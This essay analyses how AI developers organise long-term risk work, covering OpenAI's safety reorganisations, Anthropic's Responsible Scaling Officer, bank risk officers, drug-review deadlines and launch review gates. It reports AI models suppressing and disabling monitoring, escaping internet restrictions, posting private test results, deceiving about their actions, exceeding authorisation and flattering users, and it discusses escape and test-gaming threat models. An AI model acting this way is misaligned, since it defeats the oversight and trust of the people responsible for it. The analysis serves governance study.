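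The separate team fails in this example because it reports late, which separate teams don't have to do. If the company invited the team to the planning meeting, the team would have a 90% chance of getting the change made, with a two-week delay. Much of Mark Chen's argument supports giving the team early access, which executives can do without changing who reports to whom. His argument gives weaker support for putting research and safety under one head.

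A better argument for the joint head is that release staff need a reason to act on the analysis. When safety and research have different bosses, the safety boss can ask researchers to change a training run but can't promote them for doing it. As joint head, Glaese can do both. If she rewards researchers as much for following up a warning as for meeting a deadline, they have a reason to act that a separate safety team couldn't give them alone.

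The result then depends on what Glaese is judged by. Two department heads who disagree about a risk have to take the dispute to someone above them, who hears both sides and decides. A joint head can settle the same dispute in private, perhaps sensibly, without anyone above her knowing about it. She also has to answer for both safety and research progress, and progress is far easier to measure. She is then like the employee in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model who has two tasks and is rewarded mainly for one. Integration can move the conflict between safety and progress from the engineers to their boss without resolving it.

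Dividing risk analysis by subject can also leave nobody studying how a model's abilities combine. Suppose one specialist finds that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not good enough to cross the threshold for cyberattacks. Another finds that it can work for days without supervision, also below the relevant threshold. Each can correctly report that the model has passed, but a model with both abilities might break out of a test and keep going, which neither specialist was asked to consider. Somebody has to study the abilities together, which a central team does more or less by default. Specialists in different departments do it only if someone arranges it.

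Embedded staff may also find it harder to object, since the colleagues whose plans they question often judge their work. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 provides some evidence of how safe its staff feel raising concerns. The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, had worked on safety cases, alignment tests and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they had been free to disagree openly and consult outside experts, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to do so. They wanted OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outsiders.

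OpenAI told the *Wall Street Journal* that it had dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dismissals could cause the fear that the letter describes either way. If colleagues can't tell which conduct led to the dismissals, the cautious ones will avoid anything similar, including conversations that the company would have allowed.

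A separate team wouldn't necessarily have protected them, because a company can dismiss a member of any team. But it might have given them a manager whose success depended on safety work and who would argue for them. A company could also place analysts in the training teams while a central risk group controls their pay, their promotion and a fixed part of their time. The analysts would then hear about decisions early without depending on the people who make them. The drawback would be a second chain of command, which could make coordination harder at a company whose chief research officer already complains about it.

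OpenAI's history does not show which of the two designs works better. Superalignment was a separate team and did not get the compute it was promised, but its leader had also voted to dismiss the chief executive, which may have contributed. The merger of July 2026 happened in the same month as the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI would probably have paid more attention to safety for a while after the attack however its teams were organized.

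### What a closure proves

Closing a team ends one group's shared manager, budget and purpose, but not necessarily its work.

Superalignment's closure in May 2024 was a late sign of trouble. By Kahn's account, the team had by then been failing to get chips for months. Anyone who could see the refused requests would have known much earlier that the team's work had little influence, but an outsider who checked only whether the team existed would have seen no change until it closed.

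Preparedness may be the opposite case. In September 2026, weeks after the team's reported closure, OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first time it had given any model this rating. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested safeguards, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). This shows that OpenAI was still testing for dangerous capabilities after the reorganisation. But OpenAI had already trained Astra, so the rating is much weaker evidence that anyone was still studying the models that would come after it.

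Departures are at least as hard to interpret. Axios reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, also left in July 2026. One of its sources described that summer's executive departures in general as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. ETV Bharat reports that some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. Both could be true. A public explanation from the person leaving is more informative, though it gives only one side. In October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major launches, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. Robinson's job was tied to releases, so his complaint can't be explained as frustration at being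 on a team that was removed from them and ignored.

Repeated reorganisation probably does some damage even when someone takes over every task. An analyst who changes managers has to explain again why a study that yields no result this year deserves compute, and may have to relearn which engineer can change a training run. Repenning and Sterman's idea of capability covers this kind of knowledge. None of the reports on OpenAI measures the loss, so its size is unknown.

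Companies can also reverse these decisions quickly. Madry left OpenAI in May 2026 because he wanted to make AI more useful to people. He returned in October, saying that the safety of increasingly capable AI had to become a central priority. Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, had asked him to work on the pace and implications of AI progress and how they should affect OpenAI's strategy. This work fits almost any definition of long-term risk analysis. Both men said Madry would work directly with Pachocki, but neither announced a formal title or team for the work.

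## What can a responsible officer or internal champion achieve?

When Madry returned to OpenAI, the company announced no title for him, so his work on AI progress will affect strategy only if he can persuade Pachocki and other executives. That makes him a *champion*, someone who takes up an issue inside an organisation and tries to get it decided and funded. A *responsible officer* has formal powers, such as the right to refuse approval for a launch. One person can be both, and officers who can't persuade anyone will have to refuse so often that colleagues start looking for ways around them.

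### How champions get a hearing

In *Champions of Technological Innovation* (1990), Jane Howell and Christopher Higgins matched champions, who had promoted a new technology inside their companies, with similar colleagues who had not. The champions took more risks and were more innovative. They also tried to influence others more often and used a wider variety of tactics.

This doesn't prove that persistence works. A promising technology may make its supporters persistent, and people whose ideas were failing may have given up before anyone identified them as champions. The champions Howell and Higgins studied also had something attractive to offer. A champion of long-term risk analysis usually asks for money, chips or a delay, and in return the company gets a lower chance of an accident that might never have happened anyway.

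Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford called this kind of persuasion *issue selling*. In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), a theoretical paper, they argued that executives can attend to only a few issues at once, so middle managers compete for their attention. Success depends partly on the seller's credibility, how the seller frames the issue, and which colleagues join in. Selling an issue also risks the seller's reputation, so managers may keep quiet about something they think is important.

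A later study, *Moves That Matter* (Dutton and colleagues, 2001), analysed 82 accounts in which managers described their own issue selling, and found that packaging, timing and the involvement of other people were important. The accounts came from 42 mid-level managers at a non-profit hospital, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization*. They are good evidence of what those managers believed worked, but weaker evidence of what actually worked.

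Executives at an AI company will probably act sooner on a long-term danger if an analyst explains how it affects an upcoming launch. Instead of telling them that a model two generations away might sabotage the training of its successor, the analyst could say that next autumn's launch will slip by three months unless two engineers start building a monitoring system now. Timing matters too. When OpenAI was reviewing its compute budget every quarter, a request for chips presumably had a better chance just before a review than just after one.

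Some dangers don't threaten a launch, and an analyst can't honestly claim that they do. These may include the worst dangers, if the harm would come years later and fall mainly on people outside the company. An analyst who learns which warnings get a response may gradually stop working on the others.

Champions also need executives who will listen. In *Reading the Wind* (1997), Dutton, Ashford and colleagues asked middle managers how they judged whether to raise an issue. The favourable signs managers named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture, while fear of negative consequences discouraged them. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 described this fear among their former colleagues.

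A champion who loses standing can also lose influence. Five of Kahn's sources said that Superalignment's shortage of chips got worse after Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman. A formal post should be less fragile, because its powers pass to the next holder.

### Chief risk officers before the financial crisis

Banks have long had *chief risk officers*, who are responsible for the risks of the whole bank, including those that no single trading desk can see. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examines whether banks that gave risk management more importance had smaller losses.

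Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Together these held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. Part of the index, which uses data collected by hand from the companies' filings, covers the chief risk officer: whether the company has one, whether the officer is a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's. The rest covers the board's risk committee, including its members' experience in finance and how often they meet.

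The main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about twelve days. Banks with higher index scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had a smaller share of bad loans, earned more on their assets and gave shareholders better returns.

Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between the index and share returns in ordinary years. Investors seem to have valued strong risk management only once the crisis had started, so a risk officer can't count on shareholders' support before a crisis.

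The banks with strong risk officers may instead have done better because cautious banks both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more status. Suppose that 36 of the 72 banks are cautious and lose 4% on their worst days, while the other 36 are bold and lose 8%, whatever their officers do. If 27 of the cautious banks and 9 of the bold ones have strong risk officers, then banks with strong officers lose 5% on average and the rest lose 7%. The officers would appear to have reduced losses by two percentage points, although the whole difference came from the banks' caution.

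Ellul and Yerramilli found some evidence that differences in risk management between banks last. Banks with high tail risk during the Russian debt crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next eleven years. They didn't strengthen it any more than the others did, although they had more reason to.

To allow for such differences, Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself in other years between 1995 and 2010. A higher score in one year still went with lower tail risk in the next. But a bank that became more cautious after a bad year might both sell risky assets and promote its risk officer, and its tail risk would then fall even if the promotion had no effect. Further statistical tests suggested that this couldn't explain the whole result, though they accept that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

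Some of the bias may also make the study understate the benefit of strong risk management, because banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk management, presumably out of need. On balance, the study makes it more likely than not that strong risk officers reduced losses, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much.

After the 2008 financial crisis, American law required large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* raises the concern that banks might comply but treat the officer as a nuisance. An AI company could do the same. Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures the officer's status as well as whether the post exists, so their results give no reason to expect much from an officer with only a title.

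Another difference between banks and AI companies is that a bank's tail risk falls on its own shareholders, and its risk officer can check estimates of that risk against market prices every day. An officer at an AI company has to argue about accidents that have never happened and that might mostly harm other people.

### Tools that other managers use

Pay and rank don't show how risk officers gain influence in their daily work. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo studied this at two large British banks in *How Do Risk Managers Become Influential?* (2015). At one bank, the risk managers made tools that other managers came to use in their own decisions. At the other, the risk managers also had expertise and tools, but other managers didn't make the tools part of their work in the same way, and the risk managers gained much less influence.

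A study of two banks can't rule out other differences between them, such as a better relationship with the chief executive at one of them. Still, the finding suggests a way around a problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where release staff ignore a risk report because acting on it takes effort and earns them nothing. A useful tool reduces that effort and may also help them with their own work.

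At an AI company, the tool might be part of the form that engineers fill in to request computing power. An engineer enters the size of a planned training run, and the form returns the capabilities analysts expect the model to have and the date by which work on each safeguard has to start. The engineer needs that date to plan the project and gets it without reading a 60-page forecast. The analysts also learn about the run as soon as someone submits the request.

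The tool could become a liability if nobody maintained it, because its estimates would come from earlier models and engineers might still trust them after a new training method had made them wrong. Analysts would have to keep checking the results and talking to the people who used them, and launch work can easily take up the time they need for this.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Among AI developers, the best-documented post of this kind is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Officer*. The company promised to appoint one in the first version of its policy, in 2023, and kept the post in later versions, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. Under version 3.4, in force since July 2026, the officer has six duties:

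- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments;
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
- propose changes to the policy;
- make judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies;
- receive and deal with reports that the company may have broken it.

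Reviewing contracts could matter a good deal under release pressure. If the sales team promises a customer a new model by June, an officer who objects in May is asking the company to break a contract. Reading the draft contract lets the officer object before the company makes the promise.

The officer decides the largest questions jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the two of them make the final decision on whether its assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The policy seems to require both to agree, which would let either block approval, but it has no procedure for a disagreement. The two then send their decision, the report and staff criticism of it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission.

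The agreement of both is not enough if they want to go ahead largely because competitors' models pose similar dangers anyway. The board and the Trust must then also approve the Risk Report. This extra check is sensible because the argument is most tempting when rivals are about to launch.

The officer also appears able to have the fuller version of a Risk Report sent to an outside reviewer without anyone else's consent. Anthropic must send it if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that the public version leaves out too much for outsiders to assess it. The officer can't stop a launch this way, but can make sure somebody outside the company sees the reasoning.

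The strength of the officer's veto depends on who can replace the officer, which the policy leaves open. If the chief executive could do so in a month, accepting a two-week launch delay would be quicker than finding a new officer, but replacing an officer whose objection would delay the launch by six months would allow it to happen five months sooner. The officer could then win only short delays, while a safeguard against a long-term danger may need a long one. In practice the veto is probably stronger than in this example, because dismissing the officer would also damage Anthropic's reputation for caution.

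Both known holders of the post have also been co-founders, which makes them hard to ignore. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over from Sam McCandlish, according to AI Productivity, which reported the handover together with the second version of the policy, from October 2024. A chief science officer learns about training plans early. But Kaplan has the same conflict as Glaese at OpenAI, because he helps to lead the research that the Responsible Scaling Officer might need to delay.

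His record also shows that an officer's power depends on the company's rules. Anthropic's original policy required it to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. The company dropped that promise in February 2026, and Kaplan defended the change, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. Anthropic kept the officer's post, but the officer can no longer refuse approval just by pointing to a missing safeguard. The officer now has to convince the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefits, which is closer to what a champion does.

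thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts the veto points among the commitments in the new policy that matter most. But thezvi also stresses that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, which leaves outsiders relying on trust. The officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The officer can therefore help to weaken the policy as well as enforce it.

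### Two short-lived posts at OpenAI

OpenAI's closest equivalent was its Head of Preparedness. In December 2025, more than a year after moving Madry to other work, the company was advertising the post with base pay of up to $555,000. Dylan Scandinaro got the job in February 2026, according to *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026). His duties included making sure OpenAI developed and deployed its systems safely and prepared for the risks they posed.

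Scandinaro took long-term danger seriously, writing of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" and of having little time to prevent it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Mint's *'Things to move fast'* reported that Altman called him by far the best candidate he had met for the role and said they would work closely on changes "across our entire company".

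Altman's public support was valuable, since the managers Dutton and colleagues studied looked first for a boss who would listen. But Altman did not announce that Scandinaro could stop a launch or would have a fixed budget. The salary is also weak evidence of influence, because a large salary may be ordinary in an industry that pays everyone well. For that reason, Ellul and Yerramilli compared a risk officer's pay with that of the bank's other executives.

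Within about six months, the disputed reorganisation of the Preparedness team had narrowed Scandinaro's job to one risk, self-improving AI.

OpenAI's chief futurist role was less like that of a responsible officer. The company gave Joshua Achiam the title in February 2026, when it closed his Mission Alignment team. Platformer reported no new powers to go with the title. He had left the company by mid-August. The Axios article reporting his exit named a replacement for the departing chief revenue officer but not for him.

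Achiam might have influenced executives in ways that nobody reported, and six months is too short to judge a futurist, whose forecasts would mostly concern later years. But a company gains little from creating a long-term post if its only holder leaves it within months and nobody else takes over the work.

### Comparing the posts

The three posts differ most in their formal powers and in what happened when a holder left.

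| | Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Head of Preparedness, OpenAI | Chief futurist, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to stop | Approves relevant decisions; decides on Risk Reports with the chief executive | None announced | None announced |
| Budget | Oversees whether the work has enough resources; no fixed sum | None announced | None announced |
| Reporting line | Not set in the policy | Promised close work with Altman; risk specialists now report to Jain | None announced |
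| Access to early plans | Approves development decisions as well as launches | Part of preparing for new models, but no announced right | None announced |
| Succession | Anthropic promises to keep the post; no rule for choosing a successor | General role not kept after the 2026 reorganisation | No replacement reported |

OpenAI may have given Scandinaro powers that it never published, so "none announced" doesn't mean that the holder had none. Anthropic's written powers may also be weaker in practice than they look. But published powers have the advantage of being harder to remove unnoticed. Anthropic would have to publish a policy change if it took away its officer's right to approve decisions, whereas OpenAI could end an informal arrangement without telling anyone.

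Each power is also weaker without the others. An officer who can stop a launch but learns of it in the last week has to decide when the pressure to approve is strongest. An officer who sees every plan early but has no staff must rely on analysis from teams that have their own launches to finish. Anthropic's officer is supposed to oversee resources but, as with Superalignment, has little to enforce unless the company commits to providing a fixed amount of compute by a set date.

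The reporting line matters most when the officer and the chief executive disagree. An officer who reports only to the chief executive needs the chief executive's permission to take the disagreement to the board. American banking law avoids this by having the chief risk officer also report directly to a board committee. Anthropic's board and Trust receive the joint decision and the staff's criticism of the report, but these might not show that the officer gave in reluctantly. The company could easily fix this by letting the officer send the board a separate opinion.

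Companies can easily overlook succession while a respected person holds the post. If the officer resigns over a launch and the chief executive can approve it alone until a successor arrives, the resignation removes the veto just when it is needed. A company could pass the veto to a named deputy, or to the board, from the day the post falls vacant, so that the chief executive would gain nothing by leaving it empty.

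## Do review gates hold when a launch is near?

A *review gate* is a point at which a model may not go to the next stage until named people have approved it. An officer can refuse approval only if colleagues are required to ask for it. The pressure to approve is strongest in the last weeks before a launch, when the remaining doubts may concern something nobody has measured. OpenAI launched one model update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts and held back another model in 2026. It explained both decisions publicly, which makes them useful to compare.

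### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a company post from November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. At each stage, staff evaluate the model and its safeguards, and the model must pass a safety review before it advances.

A new model starts in the research stage, where staff train and test it inside isolated computer systems. Evaluators measure its alignment and its *monitorability*, or how reliably its reasoning and actions would reveal bad behaviour. A model that writes out its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm at this stage, so reviewers mainly have to judge whether the isolation and monitoring are strong enough for this model.

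In internal deployment, employees use the model for their ordinary work. It can then access the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests for failures such as bypassing security restrictions, and replays recorded sessions from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the new model would have behaved. It also adds the filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses in public products.

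For long-term risk, the review gate before internal deployment may matter more than the one before the public launch. A model capable of sabotaging its successor's training could try as soon as employees gave it access to the code, before any customer had used it. Developers also face commercial pressure to deploy internally, since a better coding model can speed up the whole company's work.

Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more alignment and safety tests, attacks the model with automated tools and publishes the results in a report called a system card. Outside organisations also test the most capable models. Staff review the alerts that the model set off during internal use, which provide evidence from real work that laboratory tests can't. If a company cuts internal use from six weeks to one week to meet a launch date, it loses most of that evidence, even if it runs every planned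 test.

### Who advises and who decides

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reads two reports on a model. A Capabilities Report assesses whether the model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and a Safeguards Report describes the protections and how well they work. The group judges how much risk remains and recommends whether the model is safe enough to release.

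OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership approve or reject the group's recommendation, but limits what leadership may approve. If a model reaches a "High" threshold, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. These rules are firmer than the group's advice, but leadership ultimately decides which safeguards are sufficient. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

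OpenAI executives have to brief the board's Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee and the full board can together delay a launch until the executives have dealt with the committee's concerns, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. In The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, said it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Whether the committee can order a delay or only request one would matter if the chief executive refused. Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it has never needed its power or has been reluctant to use it.

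The wording also leaves it somewhat unclear how many decisions reach either body. In the November post, OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is similarly loose, stating that risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle". Staff may in practice send every important case to the group, but under release pressure an optional review is easier to skip than a required one, and nobody has to record a reason for skipping it.

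### A safety case before training continues

A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. A safety case requires the team to argue that the model is safe, and reviewers can challenge each step, whereas a model checked against a list of tests advances unless one of them finds a problem.

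A team might argue that a training run is safe because the model probably won't try to escape, probably couldn't, and would probably be noticed. If each assumption fails in one case in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together in one case in a thousand. But the ability that gets a model out of its isolated system may also let it switch off the monitors, and a model that would try to escape may also be good at hiding it. If the assumptions always fail together, the risk is one in ten, a hundred times higher.

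Reviewers of a safety case can demand evidence that the failures are independent, which three separate test results wouldn't provide. This is a practical concern at OpenAI, which reported in October 2026 that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's attorney general cites this in a lawsuit against the company, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

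On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for doing its tasks well. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for these documents, because unexpected abilities can appear each time models become more capable. The company doubted that it could yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

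The guidelines cover the model's alignment, the tasks and grading used in training, containment and monitoring. According to thezvi's summary in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they also call for written dissents and *pre-mortems*, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would all have to approve the run. Staff would need to be able to pause it and return to an earlier version of the model. The company would investigate incidents and publish its findings.

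A review gate during training would come while the run is still easy to change. The team would have to explain in writing why the next few weeks of training are safe, which requires forecasting what the model will be able to do by then. Written dissents would also leave a record of objections if leaders went ahead anyway.

thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff to the list of approvers, so that the power to stop a run isn't concentrated at one level of management. OpenAI's structure gives some reason for this, since Glaese heads both research and safety, and Jain reports to her. thezvi also doubts that even the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system.

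By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and admitted that its new requirements slowed releases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI presents the first work of its outside assessors as a complement to the safety cases. A few months is too short to know whether a weak safety case would stop a run.

### What deadlines do to reviewers

No one can compare AI developers' hurried approvals with unhurried ones, because developers have launched too few models and published too little about their reviews. Drug regulators provide better evidence, since they approve many products and can follow them for years.

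Under a 1992 US law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to complete its reviews by set dates. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Approvals clustered just before deadlines, and drugs approved then more often had safety problems later, such as withdrawal from the market or a new warning of the most serious kind.

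FDA staff, including economists, disputed the analysis, and Carpenter and his colleagues had to correct their figures. Companies withdraw few drugs for safety reasons, so reclassifying two or three can change an estimate of this kind a great deal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and three other co-authors again found that approvals bunched before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines may interfere with the last part of the discussion, when reviewers are dealing with the hardest questions.

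Difficult drugs may take longer to review. Suppose the FDA approves 80 simple drugs, of which 2 later cause serious problems, and 20 difficult ones, of which 3 do. If reviewers finish the simple drugs early and the difficult ones just before the deadline, 15% of the late approvals cause serious problems, compared with 2.5% of the early ones, even though nobody rushed. It would be fairer to compare the late approvals with drugs that the FDA approved just after a deadline, since those reviews were slow too.

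Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li avoided part of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) by studying dates unrelated to any particular drug. In several countries, approvals surged in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges were associated with more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, especially if they were approved unusually fast. They attribute this to "desk-clearing", in which regulators hurry to finish work before a natural break.

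This is stronger evidence of rushing, since a difficult drug has no obvious reason to be ready just before a holiday. But drug companies might time their applications so that certain products come up for approval in December, and the number of adverse effects reported depends partly on how many people take a drug. The studies make it likely that deadlines lead reviewers to miss problems, but they don't show how much riskier a hurried AI launch would be.

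An AI company's internal reviewers are probably under more pressure than the FDA's, because their employer earns money when they approve a product. A drug regulator can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data. AI companies could copy this by setting a deadline for the reviewers' decision but not for the launch. The product team would know when to expect an answer, and the reviewers could still say no.

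### Taking the test again

When a model fails a safety test shortly before a launch, the easiest response is to run the test again. Suppose an unsafe model wrongly passes a test 20% of the time, and it needs to pass only one of three independent attempts. It will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, so the gate stops about half of unsafe models instead of the 80% that a single test would stop.

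Banning retests would be too strict, because safe models sometimes fail by accident. If a safe model passes 90% of the time, a single test holds back one safe model in ten, while three tries reduce this to one in a thousand. A compromise is to require a model that has failed once to pass two new tests in a row:

- a safe model gets through with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9² = 98.1%;
- an unsafe model gets through with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2² = 23.2%.

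Compared with three tries, this rule delays about two more safe models in a hundred, but lets through fewer than half as many unsafe ones. The rule works only if the people who approve the launch can see every attempt. If the team shows them only the successful attempt, a model that failed twice looks the same as one that passed on the first try.

Repeated attempts to pass a test aren't independent in practice. If nobody thought to test for a danger, stricter rules for retesting won't reveal it. Teams also usually change a model after it fails, which may fix the problem or may teach the model to behave well whenever it detects a test. Reviewers therefore need some tests that the team hasn't seen, and somebody has to design these earlier than the last week before launch.

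### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI was already facing criticism for rushing, and The Decoder cited reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". Automation does help, since automated tests can cover more cases in a day than people can, but they detect only problems that somebody has already written a test for.

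That April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something unwise. OpenAI reversed the update within days and explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update did well in automated evaluations before the launch, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured sycophancy, so they had no test results to back up their impression. The company launched the update because of the good signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

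So the gate failed even though it had produced a warning. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model explains why employees work on what their company measures. Similarly, the release decision gave more weight to user approval, which had a score, than to the testers' unease, which didn't. The score was also misleading, because users may like flattery, so the behaviour that worried the testers could raise it.

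A company could avoid this without giving testers an absolute veto. When several experienced testers share a concern that no existing test covers, it could delay the launch until somebody has written a test for it, which might take a few days for a problem like flattery. OpenAI moved in this direction after the reversal by promising to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even without perfect measurements.

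### What OpenAI held back in 2026

The day before OpenAI announced its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it disclosed that it had pulled back a different unreleased model over safety concerns, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Among other things, that model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. OpenAI was therefore willing to withdraw a model before it had publicly acknowledged the larger incident. But it did so only after the model had caused trouble, so the withdrawal is little evidence that any earlier review was effective.

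On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, its next major model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. The company acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). New monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

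Glaese gave no date for ending the restrictions. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said that staff could not proceed with their work until the new requirements were met. Her approach makes the date depend on the safeguards, whereas a deadline makes reviewers fit their work into the time available. Still, OpenAI released Astra in September, after only a short delay.

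The next pause tested one of the August measures, under which staff should stop an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On September 20, an agent in training got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞. That is much longer than the rule seems to allow, although the company may have counted the 30 minutes from a later point. In November, OpenAI introduced a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds, but only after someone gives the order.

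OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until October 1. It had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). A promise like this is hard to check, because only the company knows how confident it is. OpenAI did report adding protection at two independent points before it resumed.

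On September 28, during that pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Unlike the training pauses, this gate stopped a model just before launch. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Quoting the *Wall Street Journal*, thezvi reports that the model was deceptive about its actions more often than its predecessor and that it sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission.

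GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. As with the GPT-4o update, the company had a model with an attractive improvement and a worrying change in behaviour. But this time it had tests for that behaviour, so researchers who raised concerns could point to the results.

### Working gates or a reaction to July?

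OpenAI says its stricter measures were not solely a response to the Hugging Face incident, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The August pause of Astra partly supports this, because Astra had no part in the incident and its results called for action under a threshold OpenAI had already published. Much of the framework dates from 2023, when the company's models were far from that level. If the threshold caused the pause, this is a good example of long-term risk analysis influencing a decision, since people described a danger years early and created a duty to act if it appeared.

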